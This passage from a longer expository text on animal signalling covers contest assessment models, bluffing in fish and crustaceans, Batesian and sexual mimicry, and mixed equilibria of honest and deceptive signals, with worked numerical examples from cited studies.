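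Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated punishment that benefits the punisher. Their 3,000 agents belonged to three castes of different strength, and 85% of them began as liars. The winner of a fight took part of the loser's resources, and more if the loser had lied. Winners from the weakest caste, for example, took 25% of an honest loser's resources and 50% of a liar's, even if the winners were liars themselves. When an agent ran out of resources, a new one replaced it and copied the signalling strategy of a richer member of its caste. Deception eventually disappeared under severe punishment but persisted under somewhat milder punishment, at rates that depended on the social structure.

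The simulation assumes that an animal gains an extra reward for beating a liar, but real animals may not. A wasp that defeats a bluffer gains the same rank as she would by defeating an honest rival of equal strength. The bluffer's only penalty is then the harm she suffers in a fight that honest facial markings might have prevented.

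## How contests test a claim to fighting ability

A wasp that doubts the signal on a rival's face can test it by fighting her, but fighting is dangerous. Many animals start with safer tests. Red deer stags, for example, roar at each other and walk side by side before any of them lock antlers. *Game theory in biology* traces the usual explanation to the biologist Geoffrey Parker, who argued in the 1970s that rivals use these tests to judge which of them would win an all-out fight. The likely loser can then leave unhurt. Parker expected some contests to become dangerous anyway, because safe tests may not reveal which of two nearly equal rivals is stronger.

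Much of the evidence comes from males of a dwarf cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid* (Daigle, 2001) describes their fights as having three phases in a set order. The males first display to each other, spreading their fins and gill covers. If neither gives way, they take turns beating their tails to push water at each other. In the last phase they lock jaws and wrestle until one gives up.

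A display shows how large a fish looks, but the fish can exaggerate its size by spreading its fins. When a rival beats its tail, a fish can feel some of the force behind the movement. Mouth-wrestling tests strength directly, because a weak fish cannot pull as hard as a strong one, however large it looks. The later phases therefore give better information, but they also take more energy and carry more risk of injury.

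### The sequential assessment game

In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled such fights as a sequential assessment game. Two strangers begin without knowing which is stronger. Each exchange, such as a beat of the tail, gives both a rough estimate of their relative strength. A single estimate can be badly wrong, so they repeat the behaviour, much as a statistician takes a larger sample. An animal gives up when it is certain enough that it is the weaker one.

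Franz, van der Post and colleagues, in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, use a simplified version that is easy to follow with numbers. If an animal has strength s and its rival has strength s′, the animal's reading in each round is

s − s′ + ε,

where ε is a random error with an average of zero and, in their main simulations, a standard deviation of 1. The animal adds up its readings and quits when the total falls below −T.

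If T is 3 and an animal is weaker than its rival by 1, its total falls by about 1 per round and reaches −3 after about three rounds. If it is weaker by only 0.3, this takes about ten rounds. Franz and colleagues show two sample fights with these differences in strength, in which the weaker animal gave up after 3 and 13 rounds respectively.

Repetition matters most when the rivals are closely matched. An animal that is weaker by 0.3 has a 38% chance of seeming the stronger one on its first reading. If it averages 25 readings, that chance falls to about 7%.

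A total of −3 means an average reading of −3 after one round, −1 after three rounds and −0.3 after ten. An animal therefore leaves early in a fight only if it seems far weaker than its opponent, but later a small disadvantage is enough. The threshold in Enquist and Leimar's original model similarly starts far from zero and approaches it as the fight goes on.

A lower threshold T shortens fights but makes the stronger animal more likely to quit by mistake. In the simulations, animals that used fights to establish lasting dominance evolved higher thresholds when the resource was more valuable. The earlier *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) found that selection favours short contests when the fitness lost in fighting is large relative to the value of the resource, each round is very informative, and the rivals differ greatly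 in ability.

Animals also lose the most in close fights, because these last longer. In the version by Franz and colleagues, an animal loses e^(s′ − s) units per round, so weaker animals lose more. With a difference of 1, the weaker animal loses about 2.7 units per round and the stronger one about 0.4. The fight lasts three rounds, so they lose 8.2 and 1.1 units in total. With a difference of 0.3, they lose only 1.35 and 0.74 units per round, but the fight lasts 13 rounds and the totals rise to 17.5 and 9.6. Enquist and Leimar likewise concluded that an animal loses more when it meets an equal than when it meets a stronger opponent.

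The same arithmetic shows how a long contest can expose a bluff. Suppose an animal is weaker by 1, but its display lowers its rival's first reading by 2. The rival's total after that round is about 1 − 2 = −1, not low enough to make it leave. Every later round that depends on real strength adds about 1, so the effect of the bluff soon disappears. To drive the rival off at once, the display would have to lower that first reading by about 4.

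### Tests in cichlids

The model predicts that fights will last longer and escalate further when rivals are more equal. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, tested this with pairs of males that differed clearly in weight. When the difference was smaller, fights were longer, and tail-beating was more likely to lead to mouth-wrestling. Weight predicted the winner very well, yet some fish fought opponents more than twice as heavy as themselves. Enquist and Jakobsson concluded that a fish learns only a limited amount about its rival by looking.

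Daigle asked whether each phase tests a different ability. Before staging 69 fights, Daigle weighed the males and measured their stamina and top swimming speed in a tank with flowing water. Daigle also measured aggressiveness by timing how quickly each male displayed to a smaller one. The table leaves out pairs that hardly differed in the trait.

| Phase in which the fight ended | Number of fights | Heavier fish won | Faster fish won |
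|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 11 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Tail-beating | 29 | 19 of 24 | 9 of 22 |
| Mouth-wrestling | 29 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 24 |

Heavier fish usually won the fights that ended in tail-beating, and faster swimmers usually won those that ended in mouth-wrestling. This fits the idea that the fish compare size first and physical performance later. But Daigle compared four traits in each of three phases, so one or two strong results could arise by chance. Some fish also fought up to six times, so the fights were not all independent.

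One of the model's central predictions also failed. None of the differences between rivals correlated significantly with how long they fought. Fights tended to be shorter when the weight difference was larger, but the correlation was only −0.23. Enquist and Jakobsson had chosen pairs with pronounced weight differences, which would have made such a pattern easier to find.

*Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* examined another fish, using pairs that ranged from nearly equal in weight to one fish almost five times as heavy as the other. More unequal pairs had shorter fights. As the model also predicts, the length of a phase did not depend on the weight difference when the fight went on to the next phase. The phases were less distinct than in the model, however, because different behaviours overlapped in time.

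### Do rivals compare themselves?

Shorter fights between unequal rivals can result from either mutual assessment or self-assessment. In mutual assessment, animals compare their strength with their opponent's. In self-assessment, each animal ignores its opponent and continues until it reaches its own limit, so the one with the lower limit loses.

Suppose animals have strengths from 1 to 10, and each can fight for as many minutes as its strength. If two rivals differ by 1, the loser's strength can be anything from 1 to 9, so fights last 5 minutes on average. If they differ by 8, the loser's strength must be 1 or 2, so fights last 1.5 minutes on average. Fights get shorter as the difference grows, even though no animal has assessed its rival. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* credits Taylor and Elwood with showing that researchers had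 wrongly treated this pattern as diagnostic of mutual assessment.

The better method is to examine winners and losers separately. In the example, a loser with a strength of 2 gives up after 2 minutes whether the winner's strength is 3 or 10. If it were comparing strengths, it should leave sooner against the stronger winner. However, a loser that isn't comparing strengths may also leave sooner against a stronger winner, because a strong opponent may injure it faster and so push it to its limit sooner. Biologists call this version of self-assessment cumulative assessment.

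| What makes the loser quit | Fights when the loser is stronger | Fights when the winner is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| It judges itself weaker than its rival | Longer | Shorter |
| It runs out of energy | Longer | About the same |
| Its energy losses and injuries reach its limit | Longer | Shorter |

*What Determines the Duration of War?*, which applies these methods to wars between states, explains that researchers can rule out mutual assessment if fights last longer when either side is stronger. If fights are shorter when the winner is stronger, the result is harder to interpret, because either mutual assessment or accumulated injuries can produce it.

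Other evidence can help separate the two explanations. If rivals fight without touching, injuries cannot explain why a stronger winner shortens the contest. Researchers can also compare evenly matched pairs of large animals with evenly matched pairs of small ones. If only relative strength matters, both pairs should fight for about as long. If each animal continues to its own limit and larger animals can endure more, the large pair should fight for longer.

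*Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale* illustrates the method. The larger fish won 20 of 25 fights that had a clear winner. In fights with a phase in which both fish attacked, a larger size difference went with a shorter fight, but this alone did not show how the fish decide when to give up. When the researchers analysed the two sizes separately, fights were shorter when the larger fish was bigger, while the smaller fish's size had no significant effect. This is evidence against a pure contest of endurance, but it does not exclude cumulative assessment.

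Some results fit none of the standard accounts. *Rules of engagement for resource contests in a social fish* reports that the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher* seemed to decide when to give up based on its opponent's size rather than its own. These fish live in groups and meet the same rivals repeatedly, so they may follow different rules from strangers that fight once.

In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) compared winners and losers across 36 species. They expected mutual assessment to be more common in species that fight with weapons, because an animal that always fought to its limit would accumulate more injuries over its life. They found the opposite. In the 22 species that used weapons, fights lasted longer when losers were stronger, but on average the winners' strength made no difference. Of the other 14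 species, five seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that animals with weapons may fight to their limits because defeat would remove most of their chance to reproduce. In some fig wasps, for example, losing males rarely mate, and males often kill their rivals. Animals may also be unable to gather information about a rival while exchanging blows. The average also hides exceptions, since species with opposite patterns could together produce a near-zero effect of the winner's strength. The mantis shrimp *Neogonodactylus bredinii*, which fights with weapons, does seem to use mutual assessment.

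In some species, rivals compare strengths before contact, but once they use their weapons, each fights to its own limit. A false display could deter a rival at a distance but would not influence it once the fight began.

### When signals evolve with the contest

The sequential assessment game predicts how long rivals will test each other, but not how large their signals will become. In *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024) built a model in which signal size, body size and aggressiveness evolve together. Two males compete for a female in up to three stages: display at a distance, light physical contact, and a full fight. The contest moves to the next stage only if neither male yields. If one yields, the other mates with the female, and if both yield, they share the paternity of her young.

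A male with body size B and signal size S has a perceived fighting ability of

(1 + S)B.

If a male's signal is honest, his actual fighting ability matches the ability he signals. Antlers are an example, because a stag displays them and fights with them. If the signal is dishonest, his actual ability is lower than the signal suggests. Raised fur, for instance, makes an animal look larger but does not help it fight.

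Suppose a male has B = 1.5 and S = 0.5. His perceived ability is 2.25, so he looks stronger than a rival with B = 2 and no signal. Let F be a male's own perceived ability and F′ his rival's. The probability that he seeks contact is

1/(1 + e^(−α)(F′/F)^δ).

Here α is his general readiness to escalate, which evolves, and δ measures how strongly perceived differences affect his decision. If α is 0 and δ is at the model's default of 0.5, the larger male has a 54% chance of seeking contact when his rival has no signal and a 49% chance when his rival has the signal. The signal deters him only slightly, but this small advantage to his rival can matter over many contests.

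During contact, the males learn about each other's actual ability and decide again whether to escalate. If they fight, each male's chance of winning under the default settings is his share of their combined actual ability. The smaller male's chance is 43% (1.5/3.5) if his signal is dishonest and 53% (2.25/4.25) if it is a real weapon. Mating is worth 0.7, losing a fight is worth −1, and contact is worth −0.3 to each male.

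Both honest and dishonest signals evolved to be far larger than they would be without contests. Honest signals became larger than dishonest ones because they deter rivals and help win fights, whereas dishonest signals are useful only during display. Aggressiveness was much the same with either kind of signal, because males decide whether to escalate mainly by the value of the female and what they stand to lose from contact and defeat, and these do not depend on whether the signal is honest.

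As losing a fight becomes more harmful, dishonest signals first grow and then shrink. When the harm is low, males that make contact always go on to fight. As it rises, males become less willing to make contact, so more disputes end at the display stage and dishonest signals grow. When it rises further, males start to back out after contact. Contact then becomes a safer way to discover a rival's real strength, so more males choose it and dishonest signals shrink. Honest signals first shrink and then grow.

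Dashtbali and colleagues therefore predict that dishonest signals will be largest where rivals settle most disputes by display, which biologists could test by comparing species. More surprisingly, dishonest signals also grew when males could judge perceived ability more precisely, since a male who sees his rival's apparent size more clearly may still be unable to tell how much of it is raised fur.

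That inability is an assumption of the model. Males see only the combined value (1 + S)B, so they cannot ignore the signal without also losing information about body size. Their sensitivity to the signal cannot evolve either, though Dashtbali and colleagues acknowledge that real receivers might stop responding to a very unreliable one. The model also treats both kinds of signal as equally demanding to produce, whereas raising fur is probably less demanding than growing antlers. A male uses his own inflated appearance to decide whether to make contact, so a larger false signal makes him more willing to make contact, which will expose him. A real bluffer might do better by displaying and then retreating.

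Under the default settings, body size varies by up to 40% either side of the average, but signal size varies by only 10%. Almost every male exaggerates by a similar factor, so although the signals are called "dishonest", the male that looks much stronger usually is. The same is true of stags, which all lower their larynxes. This result does not explain how a few weak animals can pass for strong ones.

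### Bluffs that few rivals test

Mantis shrimps provide a clearer case of bluffing. They compete for cavities in shallow tropical waters and defend them with club-like limbs that can smash prey or injure a rival. A resident threatens by leaning out of its den and spreading these limbs, according to a University of Alberta summary of a 1983 paper by Steger and Caldwell. Newly moulted shrimps give the same display, even though they cannot fight.

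If an intruder attacks a moulting resident anyway, the resident's soft shell gives it little protection. However, the New York Times (2006) reports that mantis shrimps rarely fight, and quotes the biologist Jonathan Rowell on why a challenger "isn't willing to take that gamble". Few shrimps are moulting at any one time, so the odds are against the challenger. According to the University of Rochester, Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons proved in a mathematical model that bluffing can persist in a stable communication system.

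Rivals will tolerate far fewer bluffers if they can test an opponent without losing much. Suppose an intruder gains 4 units by taking a cavity and loses 6 if a healthy resident beats it. If the intruder can only attack or leave, the rule for challenging badges applies, and it should attack when more than 60% of threatening residents are bluffing. Now suppose it can first make a brief test that reveals whether the resident can fight but uses up 0.5 units. Testing is worthwhile once more than 0.5/4, or 12.5%, are bluffing. Tail-beating may give cichlids a test of this kind. Mantis shrimps can learn about each other by exchanging strikes, but even the first strike may injure them.

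A male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves to attract females to his burrow and to warn off wandering males that might try to take the burrow. In some species, a male that loses this claw can bluff with its replacement, which looks much like the original but is lighter and weaker. The number of bluffers therefore depends partly on how many males have lost a claw.

A male fiddler crab's bluff fails when a rival grips his claw. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* (Swanson, George and colleagues, 2013) describes fights that usually begin with ritualised movements and end with the males gripping each other's claws. The paper cites experiments by Backwell and colleagues in which males with stronger, heavier claws tended to beat rivals of the same size, and males with regrown claws tended to lose.

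Swanson and colleagues measured claws from 21 species and calculated that a male can grip just hard enough to dent a similar-sized rival's claw, but not to crack it. Gripping a rival's claw should therefore be a less dangerous test than striking a mantis shrimp. They also found that species with more forceful claws had shorter and smaller claws for their weight, which suggests a trade-off between a claw's strength as a weapon and how easy it is to wave as a signal. If the same is true within a species, a regrown claw may be easier to wave than an original one.

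Female fiddler crabs still choose males with regrown claws. But a male needs a burrow to bring a female to, so he benefits from being chosen only while his claw deters other males, even though he would probably lose a fight using it.

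## Harmless species that copy the warning signals of dangerous ones

Some animals pass for a different species, whereas a fiddler crab with a regrown claw passes for a stronger member of its own. The scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States has no venom, but its red, black and yellow rings closely resemble those of the eastern coral snake, whose bite can kill. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862. The coral snake is the model, the kingsnake is the mimic, and the receiver is a predator that must decide whether to attack a ringed snake.

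Suppose that the predator cannot tell the two apart. It gains G by eating a mimic and loses L by attacking a member of the model species. If mimics make up a share m of all the look-alikes, an attack brings it, on average,

mG − (1 − m)L.

Attacking therefore pays when

m > L/(G + L),

which is the threshold rule for false alarms applied to prey. If L = 4 and G = 1, the threshold is 80%, so a predator should avoid every look-alike even when there are almost four mimics for each dangerous animal. If L is 99, the threshold is 99%.

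Many biologists nevertheless expected mimics to be no more common than their model species. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, report that some biologists doubted coral snake mimicry partly because the mimics are so numerous. Under the threshold rule, mimics must be the minority only if attacking the model species harms a predator less than eating a mimic benefits it.

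Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, describe a classic experiment in which Brower offered starlings ordinary mealworms and mealworms dipped in bitter quinine. Almost all the ordinary worms survived when they were rare, and fewer survived as they became more common. According to Davis Rabosky and colleagues, the ordinary worms still benefited when they outnumbered the bitter ones by nine to one. A bird that attacked only when the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm would spare worms at that ratio only if the harm from a bitter worm was at least nine times the benefit from an ordinary one. That seems a lot for a bad taste, but the calculation assumes that the bird knows the ratio and has nothing else to eat.

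### Learning, forgetting and other food

A predator that is busy with one animal cannot hunt another. If it could gain A from other prey in the same time, attacking a look-alike pays only when

m > (L + A)/(L + G).

Suppose a predator gains G = 1 from eating a mimic and loses L = 4 from attacking the dangerous species. With no other food available, attacking is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the prey it meets are mimics. Other food worth 0.5 raises this threshold to 90%. If other food is as good as the mimic, the threshold is 100% and the predator does best never to attack. Hunger lowers the threshold. If a starving bird with no other food values the mimic at 4 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 50%.

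In *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008) simulated predators that have to learn the value of look-alike prey. Each predator keeps an estimate of that value and attacks only if the estimate is at least as high as the return from other food. Each meal moves the estimate towards the value of the animal just eaten. Between meals the predator gradually forgets, and the estimate drifts back towards 1, the highest possible value.

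In a simplified example, suppose a mimic is worth 0.8 to a predator, a defended animal 0.2 and other food 0.8, and each meal moves the predator's estimate of the prey's value halfway towards the value of the animal it ate. A predator with an estimate of 0.8 attacks. If it eats a mimic, its estimate stays at 0.8 and it keeps attacking. If it eats a defended animal, its estimate falls to 0.5 and it stops. If forgetting then raises the estimate by 2% of its remaining distance from 1 in each time step, the predator starts attacking again after about 45 steps.

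Each bout of attacks ends when the predator attacks its first defended animal, so the model species loses one animal per bout, however many mimics the predator has eaten. If the predator meets a defended animal in one step out of five, a bout lasts 5 steps on average. The predator is then attacking in about 5 steps out of 50, so it attacks 10% of the look-alikes it meets. Doubling the number of mimics does not change this percentage, but halving the number of defended animals doubles the average length of a bout and raises the percentage to about 18%. In the full simulation too, mimics did not harm the model species when good alternative prey was plentiful, and the risk of attack depended more on the number of defended animals than on their ratio to mimics.

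Mimics harm the model species when other food is poor. If other food is worth 0.4, a predator that has just eaten one defended animal still estimates the worth of prey with the warning signal at 0.5, so it keeps attacking them. Eating a second defended animal would lower the estimate to 0.35, and the predator would stop. But if it eats a mimic in between, the estimate rises to 0.65, and the second defended animal lowers it only to about 0.43, so the predator attacks again. Each mimic it eats makes the warning signal seem less reliable, and defended animals suffer some of the extra attacks.

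Honma and colleagues point out that many experiments that found mimics harm defended prey kept the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic replaced a defended animal. In one experiment they cite, which kept the number of defended prey constant and supplied enough other food, mimics did not raise the attack rate. The simulation assumes that predators survive their mistakes. A predator that dies from its first coral snake bite cannot learn to avoid coral snakes, so avoidance may have to evolve through the deaths of predators that attack ringed snakes.

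### Coral snakes and clay replicas

If avoidance depends on the presence of coral snakes, ringed kingsnakes should be safe only where coral snakes live. David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this in an experiment published in 2001. They made about 1,200 snakes from plasticine and wire and put them out at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, 22 of them within the range of coral snakes (UT Austin, *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat*, 2001). Some replicas had a kingsnake's rings, some had stripes in the same colours, and some were plain brown. The striped replicas were a control in case predators simply avoided bright colours. Several weeks later the team collected the replicas, and Karin Pfennig scored the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been.

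If predators had ignored the pattern, a third of their attacks would have been on ringed snake replicas. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, reports that the share was only about 13% within the coral snake's range in Arizona. Outside the range, it was about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina, perhaps because rings are easy to see. Attacks on ringed replicas increased gradually with altitude and latitude, as coral snakes became rarer. On one Arizona mountain, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart. Coyotes and bears travel so widely that an inherited difference would be surprising over that distance, so some of them may have learned to avoid the rings.

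*The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes* (Goiran, Shine and Shine, 2022) raises doubts about experiments with clay snakes. Bite marks may come from curious or scavenging animals, and a motionless replica may not be a convincing snake. Coatis, relatives of the raccoon, avoided rubber snakes with coral snake colours but not live coral snakes. These doubts make the exact percentages uncertain, but they do not easily explain why predators avoided the same replicas inside the coral snake's range and preferred them outside it.

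Davis Rabosky and colleagues looked for the same link across the Americas by mapping the ranges of more than 1,000 snake species and reconstructing the evolution of their colours. Red and black banding evolved at least 19 times in harmless snakes. Wherever they could establish the order, the banding appeared after coral snakes had arrived. Areas rich in coral snakes had 50–100% more mimetic species than expected from their total number of snake species.

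A given locality had two to six times as many mimetic species as coral snake species. Individual mimics also outnumbered coral snakes in 70% of the map squares where coral snakes occur. Davis Rabosky and colleagues conclude that theories requiring mimics to be rarer than their model are wrong, at least for a model this deadly. Their conclusion is consistent with the threshold rule, since L is very large. But the excess of mimics depends partly on a broad definition, which counted plain red snakes with a black collar. Snake records may also misrepresent how often predators meet each kind, especially as coral snakes are secretive.

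### Mimics where the model species is missing

Where the dangerous species is absent, every animal with its warning signal is harmless, so predators should always attack. Yet harmless scarlet kingsnakes live up to 650 kilometres beyond the range of the venomous eastern coral snake, and about 60% of their range lies outside it. In *Mimics without models*, Pfennig and Mullen (2010) listed 12 well-known pairs of mimics and the species they copy among North American butterflies and snakes. In ten of these pairs, the mimic's range extended beyond that of the species it copies.

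Local predators may avoid the coral snake pattern even where coral snakes are absent. Pfennig and Mullen cite experiments in which two tropical birds, the turquoise-browed motmot and the great kiskadee, avoided sticks painted with red, yellow and black rings without having learned to. Inexperienced striated herons avoided a venomous sea snake even when they came from populations that never encounter it. Migratory birds could also keep avoiding the pattern when they move to places without coral snakes.

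The scarlet kingsnake does not easily fit this explanation. In a 2007 experiment outside the coral snake's range, predators attacked replicas with the ringed pattern more often than replicas with other patterns. The kingsnake may persist there because it arrived within the past 10,000 years, and because snakes from inside the coral snake's range keep moving out and breeding with those beyond it. Selection would then be removing the rings more slowly than migrants bring them in. However, a 2001 replica experiment mainly recorded attacks by mammals, and Karin Pfennig thought it had probably missed most attacks by hawks. If replica experiments generally miss attacks by birds, ringed snakes could be safer from birds than the tooth marks on the replicas suggest.

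Some species once thought to be harmless mimics have defences of their own. Biologists used to treat the viceroy butterfly as a harmless copy of the distasteful monarch and its close relatives, but the viceroy also contains toxins. Biologists call a resemblance between two defended species Müllerian mimicry, and each species can deter predators without the other. The viceroy's resemblance therefore doesn't need to be explained as deception, but that of harmless kingsnakes still does.

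Ries and Mullen (2008), in *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic*, used 29 years of field observations to study admiral butterflies, some of which resemble the toxic pipevine swallowtail. The swallowtail's range limited the range of its mimics, even though the mimics were more common.

Davis Rabosky and colleagues found that harmless snakes had often lost their red and black bands, mostly in the tropics, where coral snakes are most diverse. These losses are hard to explain. Mimics there might have become so numerous that they lost most of their protection, but tropical predators seem to avoid coral snake colours in general, which should have favoured snakes that kept their bands.

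### Colour forms in sea snakes

The threshold rule also predicts that mimics will do worse as they become more common in one place. Shine, Brown and Goiran looked for this effect in turtle-headed sea snakes near Noumea, New Caledonia (*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, 2022). These snakes eat fish eggs and have almost no venom. About 80% are black, 10% have black and white bands, and 10% have grey bands that darken with age. The banded forms resemble venomous sea snakes in the same bays.

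Every January from 2004 to 2021, snorkellers caught snakes by hand and microchipped them, making 2,673 captures of 1,427 snakes. A colour form's share of the population tended to fall by the following year if it was unusually common and rise if it was unusually rare. The number of snakes of each form followed the same pattern.

Shine and colleagues interpret this as negative frequency dependence caused by mimicry. But yearly counts that vary by chance around a constant average would show a similar pattern, because an unusually high count is usually followed by a lower one. The surveyors caught an estimated 54% of the resident snakes on average, so their counts could have varied by chance. In their review, Falk and colleagues point out that a mimic's success should depend on its numbers relative to the model species rather than to other forms of its own species. A stronger test would therefore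 compare the number of young banded snakes with the number of venomous snakes each year.

Annual survival did not differ between the colour forms, but that does not rule out mimicry. Shine and colleagues think the number of new snakes depends mainly on how many newborns survive, and predators may kill newborns before anyone can mark them.

Goiran and colleagues tested the effect of the bands. A snorkeller pulled a jointed, 30-centimetre lure through the water while a second swimmer recorded how large predatory fish responded. They made ten trips with each colour. Fish responded to the black lures 40 times, to the grey-banded ones 42 times and to the black-and-white ones 48 times, mostly by following them. Of the 14 attacks, 12 were on black lures, two on grey-banded ones and none on black-and-white ones. The fish clearly noticed the banded lures, so camouflage cannot explain the difference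 in attacks. No one has tested whether bands would deter fewer fish if more harmless snakes had them, because the proportions in these bays vary too little.

### Poor copies

Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black colours but are easy to tell from a wasp. If birds notice the differences, selection should make these flies better mimics. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They scanned real flies and wasps, calculated intermediate forms that do not exist in nature, and printed them in colour.

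Researchers trained wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge to open small dishes with a printed insect on each lid. Dishes with a fly on the lid contained a mealworm, and those with a wasp were empty. After three weeks, the birds usually opened the fly dishes first. The researchers then added dishes showing intermediates between fly and wasp, all containing a mealworm. After about ten days, the birds could distinguish every intermediate from a wasp, even those that were 75% wasp and looked more wasp-like to human eyes than any living hoverfly. However, they opened the 75% wasp dishes later than those with less wasp-like intermediates.

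Birds can therefore see the flaws in a hoverfly's disguise, but they may not always benefit from acting on them. A mistake in this experiment wasted only a little of a bird's time, whereas a real wasp can sting. If a predator gains G from attacking a harmless animal and loses L from attacking a dangerous one, it should attack only when the chance of danger, judged from the animal's appearance, is below G/(G + L). With G = 1, this threshold is 20% when L = 4 and 5% when L = 19.

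Suppose that, at a glance, 50% of poor mimics but only 5% of the model species have a certain look. If mimics and models are equally common, an animal with this look has a 9% chance of being dangerous (0.05/0.55). The predator should attack if L is 4 but not if L is 19, so a rough resemblance to a very dangerous animal can be enough to protect a mimic. If there are four mimics for every model, the chance falls to about 2%, and the predator should attack at either value of L. At this ratio, if the mimics were perfect, an animal with the shared look would still have a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the predator should leave it alone when L is 19.

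Where coral snakes are abundant, predators avoid even inaccurate replicas of them, with too much red and too little black. At the edge of the coral snakes' range, where the snakes are rare, predators avoid only close copies.

Taylor and colleagues tested several other explanations for poor mimicry. One is that a mimic benefits from resembling two model species at once. They trained birds to avoid two kinds of wasp, but insects that looked halfway between the two were no better protected than insects that resembled only one to the same degree. In another experiment, domestic chicks responded mainly to colour and, less strongly, to size. Selection may therefore do little to improve a mimic's shape and pattern once its colour is right.

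Other predators were easier to fool than birds. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated an insect that looked half fly and half wasp much like a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when it looked 75% wasp. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the researchers tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, and trained them differently from the birds. But a hoverfly whose main predators are mantises would gain little from looking more like a wasp.

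*Morphological ant mimics* (2024) found little support for the idea that anatomy prevents some animals from becoming good mimics. Although a spider's body differs more from an ant's than another insect's does, the best spider mimics were almost as accurate as the best insect mimics. Imperfect mimicry may even be useful. *Beyond resemblance* (2026) links a narrow part of an ant-mimicking spider's body, which makes it look less like its model species, to better survival after an attack.

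### Mimicry between the sexes

An animal can also benefit from looking like the other sex of its own species. Some male bluegill sunfish look like females and so can approach another male's nest and fertilise eggs there. Small male cuttlefish take on a female's colours and posture to reach females that larger males are guarding. Unlike warning signals, which indicate danger, these signals indicate a potential mate. The deceived male loses offspring, and if he drove away visitors whose sex he doubted, real females would lose access to him too.

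In many damselfly species, some females have the males' colours. Mating can last for hours, during which a female cannot feed or lay eggs and is exposed to predators, so these females may benefit if males mistake them for other males. Alternatively, males might learn to look for the most common kind of female and overlook the rarer kind, whatever it looks like. Falk and colleagues explain in their review how to distinguish these hypotheses. The success of male-like females should depend on their number relative to males if they are mimics, but on their number relative to ordinary females if they benefit only from being rare.

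The evidence is more direct in a hummingbird, the white-necked jacobin. Males have blue heads and white bellies, while most adult females are green with mottled throats. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2021) caught 436 jacobins in Panama and found that 28.6% of the females had male plumage (*Male-like ornamentation in female hummingbirds results from social harassment*). All young females have it, and about 20% keep it as adults. It probably doesn't serve to attract mates, because it is most common in females too young to breed.

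The researchers placed pairs of stuffed birds on feeders and recorded the first aggressive or sexual act of each visiting hummingbird. When a pair included a green female, visitors directed most of their aggression at her. When both birds had male plumage, visitors showed no preference for attacking the male or the female. Male plumage itself therefore seems to deter attacks, including those by other hummingbird species.

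Falk and colleagues also recorded 88,528 visits by tagged birds to 28 feeders. Females with male plumage fed more often and for longer than green females, and the difference in feeding time was larger at feeders with more sugar. But only 15 of the tagged females had male plumage, and they may have differed from the other 36 in strength or boldness as well as colour. Their plumage is an honest signal of fighting ability if they can fight as well as males, which the study could not determine.

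If females with male plumage are weaker than males, the rule for challenging badges explains why their disguise could work. The tagged birds included 103 males, so about 13% of the birds with male plumage were female. If rivals met the two sexes in those proportions, challenging a blue bird would be worthwhile only if a rival gained about seven times as much by displacing a female as it lost by fighting a male. As more females adopt the plumage, challenges become worthwhile for smaller gains, and males have to fight for nectar that their colours alone would once have secured. Researchers have not yet measured this harm in the wild.

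Bright male plumage can also put females at a disadvantage by attracting predators to a nest. In the University of Washington's account of a 2025 mathematical model of these birds, Zollman adds that if every female copied the males, other birds would stop believing the signal.

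## Stable mixtures of honest and deceptive signallers

Male plumage should protect a female jacobin less as more females have it. At some proportion, cheating and honesty may bring equal fitness, and selection will then keep both. This mixture is called a hybrid equilibrium, and biologists were slow to take the idea seriously. In *Signalling among Relatives II*, Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998) mentioned hybrid equilibria but set them aside as "degenerate". By 2013, Bergstrom, Zollman and Simon Huttegger were arguing that partial honesty could explain why signals persist even when producing them reduces fitness too little to keep every signaller honest.

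### Begging that is mostly true

In the earlier example of the begging game, a needy chick loses 0.9 if it isn't fed, and a healthy one loses 0.25. Feeding either takes 0.4 from the parent, and relatedness is one half. Healthy chicks stayed quiet only if begging took at least 0.05 from them. In this variant, begging takes only 0.02, and one chick in five is needy.

Full honesty is unstable because, if begging always brought food, a healthy chick would gain 0.05 from the food and lose only 0.02 by begging. Universal begging is also unstable. Only 20% of begging chicks would be in need, so parents would do best to ignore begging, and chicks would gain nothing from it. At the hybrid equilibrium, parents do equally well by feeding or refusing a begging chick, and healthy chicks do equally well by begging or keeping quiet.

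Start with the parent. Feeding a needy chick brings it 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 through the chick and takes 0.4, a gain of 0.05. Feeding a healthy chick brings 0.125 and takes 0.4, a loss of 0.275. If x is the share of begging chicks that are needy, the parent is indifferent when

0.05x = 0.275(1 − x),

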